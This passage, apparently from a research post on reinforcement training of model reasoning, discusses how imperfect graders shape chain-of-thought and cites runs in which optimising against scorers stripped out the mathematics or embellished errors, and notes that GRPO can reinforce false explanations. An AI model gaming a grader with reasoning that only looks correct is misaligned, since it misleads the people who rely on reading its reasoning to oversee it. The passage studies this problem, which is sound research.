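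The disagreement depends on how well a grader can tell correct reasoning from reasoning that only looks correct. Training the reasoning text against a perfect grader would mostly remove mistakes. With the scorers that Tiwari and colleagues tested, this training removed the mathematics in one run and embellished the errors in the other.

Scoring only actions reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it. Under GRPO, rewarding a good crop also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. This favours reasoning that leads to good crops, whether or not it would persuade a reader. It can also reinforce a false explanation that happened to come before a good crop.
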